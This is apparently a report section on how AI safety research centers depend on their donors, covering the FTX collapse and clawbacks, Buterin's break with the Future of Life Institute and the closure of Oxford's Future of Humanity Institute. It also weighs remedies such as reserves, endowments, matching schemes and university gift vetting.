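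Two facts count in the report's favor. It states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted, according to the copy of its opening in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shlegeris also criticized the scope in public. But outsiders can't inspect the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and the team relied on AI models to read much of the material. METR's chief scientist called that AI analysis "very credulous" toward the agents' own reasoning. OpenAI's separate report drew partly on the outside team's work, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent reports would be.

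Coefficient's grant therefore gives little reason to doubt the investigators' findings about the agents, but the agreement with OpenAI is a strong reason not to treat those findings as a judgment on the company's security.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has a similar weakness. In September 2026 the company announced an eight-week agreement that gives METR access to employees and internal transcripts. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. AI evaluators have no such rule, and they would still lack one if every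 foundation sold all its shares in AI companies.

### A checklist for journalists and officials

Before relying on a center's report, a journalist or official can do the following:

- Find out who first gave the money, and what share of the team's budget it covered when the team did the work.
- Write down which conclusion the donor would prefer before reading the findings. If either result could suit the donor, the funding is no guide to the direction of any bias.
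- Separate claims that other people can check from the authors' judgments, and apply any discount for funding to the judgments.
- Look for findings that the donor would dislike, and give them extra weight.
- Ask who chose the scope, controlled access to the data and could stop publication.
- Look for support from a group with different donors and its own data.
- Ask the center's critics who pays them and what they own.

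## What happened when donors withdrew, objected or were disgraced

Centers find out how much they depend on a donor when the donor goes bankrupt, criticizes them in public, goes into a conflicting business or lets a grant run out. In one case the donor was willing to keep paying, but the university stopped the work. The cases can be compared by the cash each center lost, the staff or projects it lost, the harm to its reputation, and the time it took to recover.

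### The fall of FTX

In early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made his fortune with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund, a charity that funded AI safety and biosecurity. FTX ran short of cash that November and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reports that the fund's team resigned the day before the filing. They wrote in their resignation letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

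Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, reports that the fund had by then pledged $160 million, including money for a lot of AI safety research and for prizes at machine learning conferences for spotting dangerous behavior in AI models. Any center that hired staff in the hope of larger sums later was relying on a press statement, and accounts of how much the fund planned to give differ widely. According to Reynolds, FTX planned to spend $1 billion at a rate of $100 million a year, while Kahn says the fund promised as much as $1 billion every year.

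The fund had already paid some of the $160 million, so the amount grantees never received was smaller. Grantees still waiting for promised money lost expected income. Those that had received money but not spent it might have to return it. Those that had already spent it might owe the same sum, with nothing set aside to pay it.

#### Why an estate can reclaim money already spent

The demand for repayment, or clawback, follows from the ordinary rules of American bankruptcy:

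1. After the filing, new managers took charge of FTX and began collecting money for its creditors, mostly customers who could not withdraw their deposits.
2. Federal law lets them challenge payments the company made in the two years before it filed, and state laws often reach back further. For FTX the two years began in November 2020, so they covered the Future Fund's whole existence.
3. The managers can challenge a payment if the company meant to cheat its creditors. They can also challenge it if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A donation gives a company nothing it can use to pay its debts, so almost any gift from an insolvent company is open to challenge.
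4. A recipient can defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith and gave something of value. A caterer who supplied lunches can show both. A research center can usually show only good faith. The law protects some charitable gifts by individuals, but that protection doesn't extend to gifts by companies.
5. A court can order the recipient to pay back the value of what it received. The claim is then a debt like any other, and it makes no difference that the original dollars went on salaries. The employees earned their wages and keep them, so the center has to find the money elsewhere.

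Suppose a center received $600,000 from FTX in June 2022 and had spent $400,000 of it by November. It has $500,000 in unrestricted reserves, including the remaining $200,000 of the grant, and spends $100,000 a month, so its reserves would last five months. If FTX's bankruptcy estate recovers the full grant, the center is immediately $100,000 short. If the estate settles for half, the center has enough left for two months. If the center hired people because the fund had promised more money, it still owes their wages, while its claim for the promised money is one of many against FTX.

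#### Who had to pay

In the largest known settlement in effective altruism, Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed many of the movement's projects, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million. This equaled everything the charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity had also handled Open Philanthropy's $400,000 grant for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2021. Using an outside charity can help a center avoid its university's delays, but projects that share one legal entity can also share its debts. A center using this route should therefore ask who else has donated to the charity.

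FTX's managers also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, about $6.5 million it had received between May and September 2022. A request for records is an early step, and the $6.5 million was the amount the estate was examining, not an amount the group had to repay.

The four main centers seem to have taken no FTX money. None appears in their known funding records, though these are incomplete for the university centers. The Future of Life Institute received only $21,898 from donors in 2022, so it cannot have had a large grant from FTX's Future Fund that year. Buterin's earlier gift meant it had no need to ask for one. Oxford's institute was under a fundraising freeze imposed by its faculty at the time, which may have inadvertently kept it from taking FTX money.

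#### One research charity's accounts

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small London charity, studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale, for instance through conflicts between AI systems. At the end of 2022 it faced a sudden funding shortfall, which it attributed to recent events. It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 percent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts so that its money would last six months. The timing suggests that FTX's collapse caused the shortfall, but the charity may instead have lost an expected grant from another donor whose fortune was in cryptocurrency.

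The Center on Long-term Risk's audited *Annual report and financial statements* for July 2021 to December 2022 show unrestricted reserves of £1.54 million, enough for nearly 11 months at its rate of spending. But those reserves included £570,000 of fixed assets, mostly office improvements, which it could not spend. Its cash in the bank, less short-term debts and restricted funds, was about £688,000, enough for less than five months.

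The table shows the same cash measure for the next two years, with figures from the Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* for 2023 and 2024.

| Accounts to the end of | Income | Spending | Unrestricted reserves | Months of spending covered by free cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (18 months) | £3.38 million | £1.72 million | £1.54 million | 4.8 |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million | £2.56 million | 11.3 |
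| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million | £2.52 million | 11.2 |

For 2022, the last column treats the £1.72 million as one year's spending. The charity does the same when setting its reserve target, because it took over its operations from a Swiss organization only during 2021 and 2022.

The charity rebuilt its cash within a year. It spent more in 2023 than in the previous period, but much of the increase was a write-down of the office, which used no cash. Staff costs rose only from £882,000 to £937,000. The 30 percent cut therefore seems mainly to have canceled planned growth and kept the charity about the same size. That matters to the people it would have hired, but it is a much smaller loss than closing a program.

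The charity had made the shortage worse by spending £567,000, about four months' spending, on improvements to its office shortly before. Without that expense, it would have had nearly nine months of cash. In 2023 it gave notice to leave the building at the end of 2024, and it set a goal of raising its reserves, including promised money, from six months' spending to 12. It may also have wanted to leave because rent and maintenance took more than a fifth of its spending in 2023.

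Grants supplied £3.02 million of the £3.04 million the charity received in 2023. Individuals gave it only £8,904 directly, though affiliated charities in Switzerland, Germany and the United States also collected donations on its behalf. The charity names Polaris Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, as one of its grantmakers and is formally affiliated with it. In the earlier accounts, related parties (people and organizations closely tied to a charity or its trustees) provided £2.73 million, or 81 percent of income. By measures of donor concentration, that is a dangerous dependence, but it probably helped in this crisis because a funder that already knew the charity well could decide quickly.

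The recovery was less secure by 2024. Income fell by 24 percent, and part of it was one-time money from the Swiss organization that had once run the project, which was passing on its funds as it closed down. The charity also scaled back its work on building a research community, but it gave reasons unrelated to FTX: new leaders, a new strategy and the end of temporary contracts.

#### Reputation, and who filled the gap

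The FTX scandal embarrassed people who had never taken the company's money. Kahn points out that the Future Fund's chief executive and advisers were all prominent in effective altruism, and that Bankman-Fried credited the movement with his choice of career. William MacAskill replied that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned" the movement's principles. A center that returned all of its FTX money could still be linked to the scandal through its staff, advisers or ideas.

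In the week of the collapse, Kahn warned that AI safety research might have much less money and that disillusioned students might stay away. Any shortage of money was temporary, since philanthropic funding for AI safety reached roughly $554 million in 2025, more than three times what the Future Fund had pledged in 2022. The warning about students remains untested because there is no comparable count of those who chose another career.

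Open Philanthropy helped in the short term by inviting applications from groups that had lost FTX money. It also became more selective about new grants in this area, because more applicants were competing for less money. The loss of FTX therefore left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which was already funding it.

### Buterin's objection

In March 2026 Vitalik Buterin said publicly that he was no longer closely aligned with the Future of Life Institute. He objected to the course it had taken since he gave it cryptocurrency in 2021. That gift still pays for the institute's work, and because Buterin attached no conditions to it, he had no claim on the money.

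The institute lost no cash when Buterin withdrew, because its directors and the related Lightcone Foundation already controlled what remained of the gift. If every outside donor of 2024 had also withdrawn, the institute would have lost less than it spends in two days.

Paying in installments would have given the institute's largest donor great power over it. Suppose he had sold the tokens himself for $500 million and given the institute $50 million a year for ten years, deciding each year whether to continue. By March 2026 he would still have held about half the money, and the institute would have had to change its plans, persuade him or shrink. Paying everything at once protected the institute's independence and left him no remedy except a public statement.

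A gift a thousand times an organization's yearly income will turn it into a different organization, so its record is a poor guide to what it will do. Donors who care about the recipient's methods as well as its goal need to specify those methods in the terms of the gift.

The institute's finances needed no time to recover, but the effect on its reputation is harder to judge. Opponents can now cite its own benefactor against it, though the dispute also supports its claim that he does not direct its work. It is too soon to tell whether the institute has lost any allies because of the criticism.

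### When a donor's interests change

#### Musk and the AI companies

Elon Musk's relationship to AI safety research changed after he funded it. In 2015 he financed the Future of Life Institute's grant competition. He co-founded OpenAI later that year, partly because, according to Kahn, he shared the belief that advanced AI would either transform the world or end humanity. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and registered his own AI company, xAI.

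Musk's change of position took no money from the centers. He had already made the gift, and the institute's accounts after 2021 leave little room for later gifts of that size. The researchers who won grants in 2015 had years to finish their work before xAI existed. But the change did make people view the institute's work less favorably, because a pause on the most powerful systems would have helped a newcomer like xAI catch up with OpenAI.

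To judge that suspicion, it helps to know when the donor paid, when the donor acquired the conflicting interest, and when the center did the work. A paper that a grantee published in 2017 cannot have served a company founded in 2023. Musk was, however, preparing to compete with the leading companies when he signed the open letter. His signature is still weak evidence that he shaped the letter's demand, because he was one of thousands of signatories and the institute had promoted caution about AI for years. But it is a good reason for a center to ask its prominent supporters what they own before it publishes their names.

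The institute refuses donations from AI companies, including xAI, but its policy as written does not cover personal gifts from their owners. This would matter if Musk offered money again. No one can say when an institution will recover from this kind of association, because readers will keep seeing the names together for as long as the old grant list is online.

#### What Good Ventures stopped funding

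In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several subjects it had supported through Open Philanthropy, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates and whether AI systems could have minds that matter morally.

When a donor withdraws from a subject in this way, a center can lose part of its program while keeping the donor. The Future of Humanity Institute could have been affected, because Sandberg mentions that Robert Long led a program there on digital minds, which examined what sentient AI would mean for ethics and policy. But Oxford closed the institute in April 2024 for other reasons. At Cambridge, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk won money from Open Philanthropy that spring. The Future of Life Institute had relied on Buterin's gift since 2021. So none of the four centers is known to have lost funding this way.

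Open Philanthropy gave $3 million in 2023 to Lightcone Infrastructure, Oliver Habryka's organization, which afterwards had to look to other donors for its budget. Lightcone runs a venue and online forums used by people who study AI risk, so the change may have indirectly affected the research centers, but no one has measured the effect.

### When a grant reaches its term

The Oxford Martin School, the Future of Humanity Institute's first patron, stopped funding it in 2015, according to the University of Oxford. By Sandberg's figures, the school's last large grant was worth £1.2 million over three years. The institute therefore lost about £400,000 a year, a large sum for a group whose whole budget two years later was around £1 million.

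The Future of Humanity Institute seems not to have run short of money. Funding from the insurer Amlin lasted until 2016 and covered the gap. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and Sandberg says funding rose substantially after its success. Grants from the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council and Open Philanthropy followed.

One line of research did leave the institute. Under the school's program on future technology, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had developed a way to estimate which jobs computers could take over, and they concluded that 47 percent might be at risk. Sandberg records that this work continued at another Oxford Martin program, on technology and employment. The project kept its staff and stayed at the university. It had been among the most cited research connected with the institute, though it was not closely related to human extinction.

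The institute's reputation did not suffer, and many of its researchers went on working with the school. A grant that ends on a known date doesn't reflect badly on the recipient, and it gives managers years to prepare. The institute was also lucky that the book sold well. Otherwise it would have entered 2016 without Martin School money, with Amlin's funding about to end and little record of attracting large private gifts. Even in early 2017, well after its income had recovered, its reserves covered only about four months' spending, which left it vulnerable to another loss of funding.

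### The donor stayed and the university stopped the work

The largest loss at any of the four centers was the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, when its main funder, Open Philanthropy, was still willing to pay. Open Philanthropy had offered the institute up to £13.3 million in 2018. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

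Open Philanthropy was clearly willing to keep funding the institute. In February 2020 it recommended $939,263 for new doctoral students there. Its page for the 2018 award also lists $3,121,861 over two years, recommended in 2021, for the institute's programs for early-career researchers. Including the $400,000 that went through Effective Ventures, new grants from the year of the freeze onward came to nearly $4.5 million.

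The $3.1 million grant complicates Sandberg's account, because Open Philanthropy made it through the University of Oxford. The freeze evidently did not stop every gift. The faculty may have made an exception for existing programs, or the university may have accepted the money outside the normal route. In principle, a hiring freeze also does not block money for doctoral students, because they are not employees.

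#### How much of the 2018 award stayed unspent

Sandberg says "a large part" of the 2018 award remained unspent but gives no figure. A rough minimum is £3.6 million to £4.3 million, depending on the exchange rate, or 27 to 32 percent of the maximum award. Open Philanthropy had still not committed that amount when it last updated its page on the award, in January 2021. The money depended on hiring, which the faculty had by then frozen, so the institute almost certainly never received it.

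The true figure is probably higher. Some of the committed money may have stayed in the university's accounts because the institute could not fill the posts it was meant to fund. The freeze began in the second or third year of the planned three-year award. Only the university's ledger for the grant would show how much was left at the end and whether Oxford returned it, moved it to another purpose or kept it for the institute's former staff.

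Sandberg blames the hiring problems initially on the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments, and later on the freezes. A philosophy faculty that normally hires a few people a year would have struggled with dozens of posts even if it had welcomed them. Senior researchers whose main subject was not philosophy and people without a conventional academic career were nearly impossible to appoint, although an institute working on AI and pandemics often needed them.

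#### How a freeze empties an institute

The institute's own employment policy made it unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze. It gave people contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to about 30 percent of them. He defends the policy as the only way to take chances on unusual candidates, since the university made dismissal almost impossible.

The institute could shrink quickly once it stopped replacing staff who left. Suppose all 40 staff at its peak had contracts averaging two and a half years, with end dates spread evenly. Sixteen contracts would end each year, and if 30 percent of those were extended, about 11 people would leave in the first year without being dismissed. The real departures were less even, since the governance team left together in 2021 and some researchers had longer posts. But losses on this scale explain how a freeze on new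 appointments could remove most of the staff within three years.

In 2022 the institute also lost the ability to update its website, so its public statement of purpose stayed unchanged until the institute closed. This mattered much less than the loss of its researchers, but no donation could fix the website problem.

#### Why the money gave the donor no power over the faculty

The 2018 award was the largest donation in the faculty's history, but it gave the donor very little bargaining power. The money could be spent only on the institute, so the faculty's own lecturers and students lost next to nothing when it sat idle. In the terms of resource dependence theory, the institute depended on the faculty, whose permission it needed, but the faculty did not depend on the grant. Under Open Philanthropy's condition on hiring, each post the faculty refused also reduced the money the institute could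 claim.

The faculty may have had good reasons. It was legally and practically responsible for a group that had grown quickly, ran on its own informal rules and worked mostly outside philosophy. Sandberg admits that the institute made "serious missteps" in its communications with other parts of the university and kept its loose early structure after outgrowing it. His account and the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, which refers to "administrative headwinds", both give the institute's side. Minutes of the faculty's decisions in 2020 and 2023 would show which of these problems it had in mind.

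The institute never recovered as an organization, but much of its work recovered elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI became independent in 2021 and succeeded. Other former staff started or joined new nonprofits, and some stayed at Oxford in other posts. The institute also kept its reputation among people who cared about its subjects, because its closure did not discredit its research. Although money held for a vacancy achieved nothing, funders can take some comfort that the money spent on training people was still useful after the institute closed.

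### The losses compared

The table gives the four facts for each case. "None known" means that the public records show no loss, but there may have been one.

| Case | Cash lost | Staff or projects lost | Reputation lost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX collapse: Center on Long-Term Risk | Amount not public; planned 2023 budget cut by 30% | Pay cuts and canceled growth | None known | About a year |
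| FTX collapse: Effective Ventures | $26.8 million repaid | Not known | Serious, through its ties to effective altruism | Over a year to reach a settlement |
| Buterin's objection: Future of Life Institute | None | None known | Public criticism from its largest donor | None needed for money; too soon to tell for reputation |
| Musk's AI company: Future of Life Institute | None known | None known | Suspicion about the 2023 open letter | No clear end |
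| Good Ventures' withdrawals: the four centers | None known | None known | None known | None needed |
| End of Martin School funding: Future of Humanity Institute | About £400,000 a year | Research on jobs and automation | None | Almost none, because other grants overlapped |
| Faculty freeze: Future of Humanity Institute | At least £3.6 million never received | All of about 40 posts, over four years | Little among those who valued its work | Never; some teams continued elsewhere |

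## Ways to reduce dependence and what each costs

Donor dependence has four parts: concentration of income, control over the work, shared reputation and continuity. No remedy addresses all four, and some improve one while worsening another. Every remedy takes money or staff time that could have gone into research, so a director should first work out which part is causing the problem.

### More funders

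Finding more funders makes a center's funding less concentrated. The center can then more easily survive losing one funder or refuse a donor's request, because it has other sources of money. The main cost is senior staff time. An application that takes six weeks at £2,000 a week costs £12,000, so if one in five succeeds, each grant costs £60,000 to win. Applying for £200,000 grants is worth that effort, but applying for £50,000 grants loses money on average.

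Every new donor also brings some risk to the center's reputation. If each donor has a 2 percent chance of a scandal over ten years, a center with ten donors has an 18 percent chance of at least one. A scandal involving a tenth of the center's income does less financial damage than one involving all of it, but may produce the same headlines.

Adding funders does not make a center less dependent if the new money comes from the same fortune as the old, or if the new funders all hold shares in the same company. It can also fail if small funders rely on a large foundation's judgment, because they may leave when it does.

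### Matching schemes

In a matching scheme, a donor promises to pay in proportion to what the center raises from others. This is meant to make the center's funding less concentrated, but the donor's share of income is a poor measure of whether it has worked.

Suppose one donor provides £600,000 of a center's £1 million income, or 60 percent. The donor now gives £300,000 unconditionally and up to £300,000 more to match new money one to one. The other funders still give £400,000.

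| New money raised | Donor pays | Total income | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £300,000 | £700,000 | 43% |
| £100,000 | £400,000 | £900,000 | 44% |
| £300,000 | £600,000 | £1,300,000 | 46% |

The donor's share is lowest when the center raises no new money and loses 30 percent of its income. Money from everyone else is a better measure of success, and it is £400,000 in the first row and £700,000 in the last.

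A donor may instead offer the match on top of the existing £600,000. If the center raises £300,000, a one-to-one match lowers the donor's share from 60 percent to 56 percent, but a three-to-one match raises it to 68 percent. A match of m to one lowers a donor's share only if m is less than s/(1 − s), where s is the share before the match. For a 60 percent share, the limit is 1.5.

Matching makes a center's budget less certain, so the center can't hire until it knows how much it has raised. Matching achieves nothing if other donors just bring forward gifts they had planned for next year. It can also double the loss when an outside donor leaves, because the matching money goes too. This may have been a danger with the Isaac Newton Trust's match at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

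### Reserves

Reserves help a center keep operating if it loses a donor. They also weaken the donor's control, because a center that can survive a year without the donor can say no, but they don't help the center's reputation.

Charities often aim for a fixed number of months' spending, but a center with one dominant funder needs more than a center with ten equal ones. A better rule is:

reserve target = (monthly gap if the largest funder leaves × months needed to replace the money) + closing costs

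Closing costs are notice pay and redundancy payments for posts the center can't keep. A center that spends £1 million a year and gets half of it from one donor would be short about £42,000 a month if that donor left. If it needs 12 months to find new money and £100,000 for closing costs, its reserve target is £600,000, or about seven months' spending. With ten equal funders and closing costs of £20,000, the target for covering the loss of one funder would be £120,000.

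If the first center saved 5 percent of its income each year, it would need 12 years to save that much, so it makes sense to ask the largest donor for a one-time grant. Most of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was for reserves. Open Philanthropy planned to ask afterwards whether and how the extra reserves had been useful. Few funders can judge that well, because the benefit of reserves is often that a crisis doesn't happen.

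Money held in reserve isn't spent on research. A £600,000 reserve could instead pay eight researchers for a year at £75,000 each, and some donors will see a large reserve as a reason to give elsewhere. A reserve also stops protecting a center if it doesn't grow with spending, or if the money is in office improvements that nobody can sell. At a university, a reserve can also fail because the host controls it. The Oxford institute had plenty of cash when its faculty stopped it from hiring.

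### Competitive public grants

Research council grants make a center's funding less concentrated and reduce private donors' control over it. They also help the center's reputation, because other academics have judged the proposal. But the center has to do the project it described.

These grants are slow and uncertain. CSER's bid for European Research Council funding, for example, failed in the final round. If one bid in six succeeds and a center submits two a year, it has a 31 percent chance of winning something in the first year. After three years and six bids, it still has a one in three chance of having won nothing. That chance is probably higher in practice, because reviewers who dislike a new field are likely to reject several of its bids for the same reason.

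Public grants work better as a second source of income than as a replacement for a donor who has just left. They also provide little continuity, because each one funds a project and then ends.

### Permanent university posts

When a university pays a researcher from its own budget, no donor can end the job. This improves continuity and gives the researcher more freedom to publish unwelcome findings. A donor can also endow the post, as Carl Feinberg did at CSER. A professorship that costs £150,000 a year needs an endowment of £3.75 million if the university withdraws 4 percent a year.

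A university that appoints a professor commits itself for perhaps 30 years, so it will want control over the appointment and will usually expect teaching. A department may choose someone who fits its own discipline better than the center's subject. The professor may also lose interest in extinction risk after five years, and the center can't replace them. At Oxford, the trouble came from the host, so more university posts would have made the institute more dependent on the faculty that was already blocking its hiring.

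A common compromise is for a donor to fund a position for its first five years and the university to fund it afterwards. The center should get the university's promise in writing before advertising the position. Otherwise, a university short of money in year five may say it only agreed to consider taking over the funding.

### Keeping donors off the board

A donor without a board seat can't vote on the budget or on who runs the center. But the center loses the donor's advice, and some donors will give less if they have no say. Keeping the donor off the board does little to reduce dependence if the donor picks the board members, or if staff guess what the donor wants and act on it.

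The Future of Life Institute has kept Jaan Tallinn on its board and relies mainly on disclosure for protection. According to its 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, all directors and officers filed annual disclosure statements, and the entire board reviewed them and identified no conflicts that year. Tallinn's Anthropic shares may still create a conflict, because the board may have counted only direct dealings with the institute.

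A center that wants to keep a donor's advice can offer the donor a seat on an advisory council that has no votes. If the donor is already a director, the center can require them to leave the room for decisions that affect companies in which they own a substantial stake, and have someone outside the board review the disclosures.

### Endowments

An endowment does the most for continuity and control, because the donor has no further payment to withhold. It is also by far the most expensive remedy. The capital a center needs is

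capital = annual spending ÷ sustainable withdrawal rate

A center that spends £1 million a year needs an endowment of £25 million if it withdraws 4 percent a year. If investments earn 7 percent and prices rise 3 percent, withdrawing 4 percent preserves the endowment's buying power. The center would need £33 million at a more cautious 3 percent, or £20 million at 5 percent. Academic salaries can rise faster than prices, which is a reason to choose a lower rate.

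The same £25 million could instead pay for a center two and a half times as large for ten years, even if the money earned nothing. A donor who expects the most dangerous technologies to arrive within a decade will find that option hard to turn down.

A market fall can also reduce what the center can spend. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute's investments lost 28 percent of its opening balance. A similar loss would cut a £25 million endowment to £18 million, and a 4 percent annual withdrawal from £1 million to £720,000. Many institutions soften such shocks by withdrawing a percentage of the endowment's average value over three years. If the endowment had been worth £25 million in each of the two previous years, the center could withdraw about £907,000 and would have more time to adjust.

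#### Whether the Future of Life Institute lives on its returns

The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025. To cover that much each year by withdrawing 4 percent of an endowment, it would need about $1.15 billion. Excluding the $26.7 million it gave in grants to others, it would need about $490 million.

The institute itself holds almost none of that. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which include an auditor's opinion, show net assets of $4.3 million, little more than one month's spending. They also show that the related Lightcone Foundation gave the institute $45,197,838, while all other donors together gave $36,821.

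Lightcone's own capital is less certain. Kindora appears to list Lightcone's total assets as $174.4 million, probably at the end of 2024. The figures aren't labeled, but if they are in the same order as on Kindora's page about the institute, Lightcone took in $9.7 million that year and spent $34.1 million. In 2024 Lightcone paid the institute in investments instead of cash, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and the institute sold $18.6 million of investments that year.

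If the $174.4 million is right, the 2025 payment took about 26 percent of Lightcone's assets, while a 4 percent withdrawal would have been $7 million. With returns of 5 percent a year and no other grants, Lightcone could keep paying $45.2 million a year only through 2028.

There may be more money elsewhere. Lightcone's assets, the $30.75 million put into donor-advised funds, the Future of Life Foundation's $25 million and the untraced $180.9 million from 2022 would total about $410 million if none of it had been spent. That total would have to nearly triple for annual withdrawals of 4 percent to cover the 2025 budget. The full capital isn't public, but the institute is almost certainly spending it down.

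This may be a sensible choice for a board that thinks the next few years will decide how AI turns out. But it fits badly with the institute's claim that the endowment provides "long-term stability". The audited statements record no fundraising activities in 2025. If the capital runs out, the institute will have to raise tens of millions of dollars a year with almost no current donors and little recent practice at fundraising.

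#### An institute that answers only to its board

An endowment frees an institute from troublesome donors, but it also removes a check on managers, who have more reason to explain their decisions when a donor can stop giving. When Vitalik Buterin publicly objected to how the Future of Life Institute had used his gift, its directors had no financial reason to listen.

The Future of Life Institute reported on its 2024 return, as Siviq reproduces it, that no outside members or other people elect its directors or have to approve the board's decisions. Two of the five directors are related to each other. The institute also reported paying $470,826 in payroll expenses to one director in 2025 and $333,185 in consulting fees to one director, without naming either. As a safeguard, a subcommittee of independent members set pay in 2024, using comparable American nonprofits as a guide, but the board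 itself chooses that subcommittee.

Universities partly solve this problem, since an endowed center still has to satisfy its host. An independent institute needs other checks, such as fixed terms for directors, a board majority with no family or financial ties to one another, and an outside review every few years that the institute must publish. A donor can make these checks conditions of the gift, but after an unconditional gift, only the board can adopt them.

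### Refusing gifts

Refusing money from certain donors mainly protects a center's reputation. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It also refuses all government money, which rules out research council grants.

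The policy is clear about companies but leaves several other routes open:

- Founders, employees and other shareholders can still give as individuals.
- A foundation or donor-advised fund can give money that came from AI shares.
- Free computing or access to AI models may not count as a donation.
- The rule covers gifts and not investments. Lightcone's 2022 return, as Siviq reproduces it, doesn't name the publicly traded securities it held, and a broad stock-market fund would include the largest technology firms.

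The institute could close the first two gaps by asking each large donor to disclose any substantial stake in an AI company, then publishing the answer or declining the gift. This rule would be harder to keep than the existing one, because much of the field's new money comes from such stakes. The institute can easily keep its existing rule while Buterin's gift lasts, but a center without an endowment might have to choose between adopting a similar rule and paying its staff.

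### How universities vet large gifts

Cambridge refers gifts above £100,000 to its Vice-Chancellor, while Oxford has a Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding. Every gift from a current student's close family needs that committee's approval under Oxford's *Policy Governing Gifts from Families of Current and Prospective students*. If the money would support the student's area of study, the committee should be especially careful and can recommend postponing acceptance. This could affect a center where a donor's child is a doctoral student. Oxford also refuses gifts whose conditions would compromise academic freedom, according to its *Oxford Donor Charter* (2024).

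Oxford's colleges do their own checks on gifts. Green Templeton College considers whether a gift would require anything illegal, restrict academic freedom, create a conflict of interest that the college can't manage, harm its reputation or damage its relations with other benefactors and staff. At University College, Oxford, staff check public information and the alumni database for gifts of £10,000 to £99,999, and can ask the university's researchers for more. The development director, the finance bursar, the college accountant and a member of the development and communications committee consider major donors who seem high-risk. All four roles concern money or fundraising, so it would help to add an academic with no stake in the gift.

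Whether a donor's gifts are reviewed also depends on how the university adds them up. Under the University of Bradford's *Gift Acceptance* procedure, gifts of £100,000 or more go to an ethics committee, and those of £500,000 or more also go to the university's council. Bradford adds together gifts from one source within 12 months, so the ethics committee would never review a donor who gave £90,000 every 13 months. Cambridge avoids this by counting everything the donor has given the unit.

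Vetting takes time, and it finds only what investigators can discover at the time. A check on Sam Bankman-Fried in early 2022 would probably have found a widely admired businessman. So a center also needs a way to deal with bad news about a donor that emerges later. Under the University of Leicester's *Philanthropic Gift Acceptance Policy*, the university can reconsider a gift it accepted in good faith if circumstances change. It can also hold money unspent in a separate account until the gift is approved.

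### Contract terms that help

Paying a grant up front reduces the donor's control and helps the center keep operating. But the donor can no longer stop paying if the work goes badly, and so may offer less. A large unspent balance also leaves more for the estate to claw back if the donor goes bankrupt. A reasonable compromise is for the donor to pay each year's money 12 months before the center needs it.

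A required notice period before a donor stops funding works like a reserve that the donor holds. If a donor gives £500,000 a year and must give 12 months' notice, the center can count on another £500,000 after learning that the funding will end. That covers the same gap as £500,000 in the bank, unless the donor is leaving because of bankruptcy.

The agreement should also give the donor no right to review findings before publication or to request changes or a delay. The donor can have a copy on publication day. An honest donor gives up little by accepting these terms, so reluctance suggests that a donor may want influence over the findings. The terms won't stop researchers from censoring themselves to win the next grant.

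Grant agreements for university centers also need a term covering what happens to the money if the host university won't let the center spend it. A clause letting the money follow the research team to another institution might have saved some of the Oxford institute's unspent 2018 award, and it would have given the faculty a reason to negotiate.

A center can quickly test how firm a promised grant is by asking how the donor has recorded it in its accounts. Under American accounting rules, the Future of Life Institute records an unconditional grant as an expense as soon as it promises the money, but records a conditional one only after the recipient has substantially met the conditions. If the donor hasn't recorded next year's payment, the center shouldn't rely on that money to hire staff.

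### A procedure for a gift worth half the budget

A center spends £1 million a year. Two funders give £300,000 each, two others give £200,000 each, and the center holds £300,000 in unrestricted reserves. A new donor offers £500,000 a year for three years.

1. **Find out whose money it is.** If the fortune is new to the center, the donor provides 33 percent of the larger income, and the effective number of funders rises from 3.8 to 4.4. If the same fortune is behind one of the £300,000 grants, the combined share is 53 percent and the effective number falls to 2.8.
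2. **Start the vetting.** The total is £1.5 million, so at Cambridge the Vice-Chancellor must decide. The checklist in Norwich University of the Arts' *Large Donations Policy* (2024) is a good start: where the money came from, whether its use fits the mission, and why the donor is giving. Sign no employment contracts before written approval.
3. **Measure the restriction.** Write down how the center would spend £500,000 if it were free to choose. If it would put £200,000 into AI and the donor requires £400,000, the gift shifts £200,000 of work. Ask the researchers whether they can defend that.
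4. **Negotiate the terms.** Ask for the first £500,000 before any hiring, 12 months' notice of any early end, no review of findings and no board seat. Ask also to put £150,000 a year into reserves.
5. **Limit the new posts to £350,000 a year.** With 12 months to replace the money and £60,000 in closing costs, the reserve target is £410,000. Reserves reach £450,000 after one year. If the center spent the whole gift on posts, the target would be £560,000 and reserves would still be £300,000.
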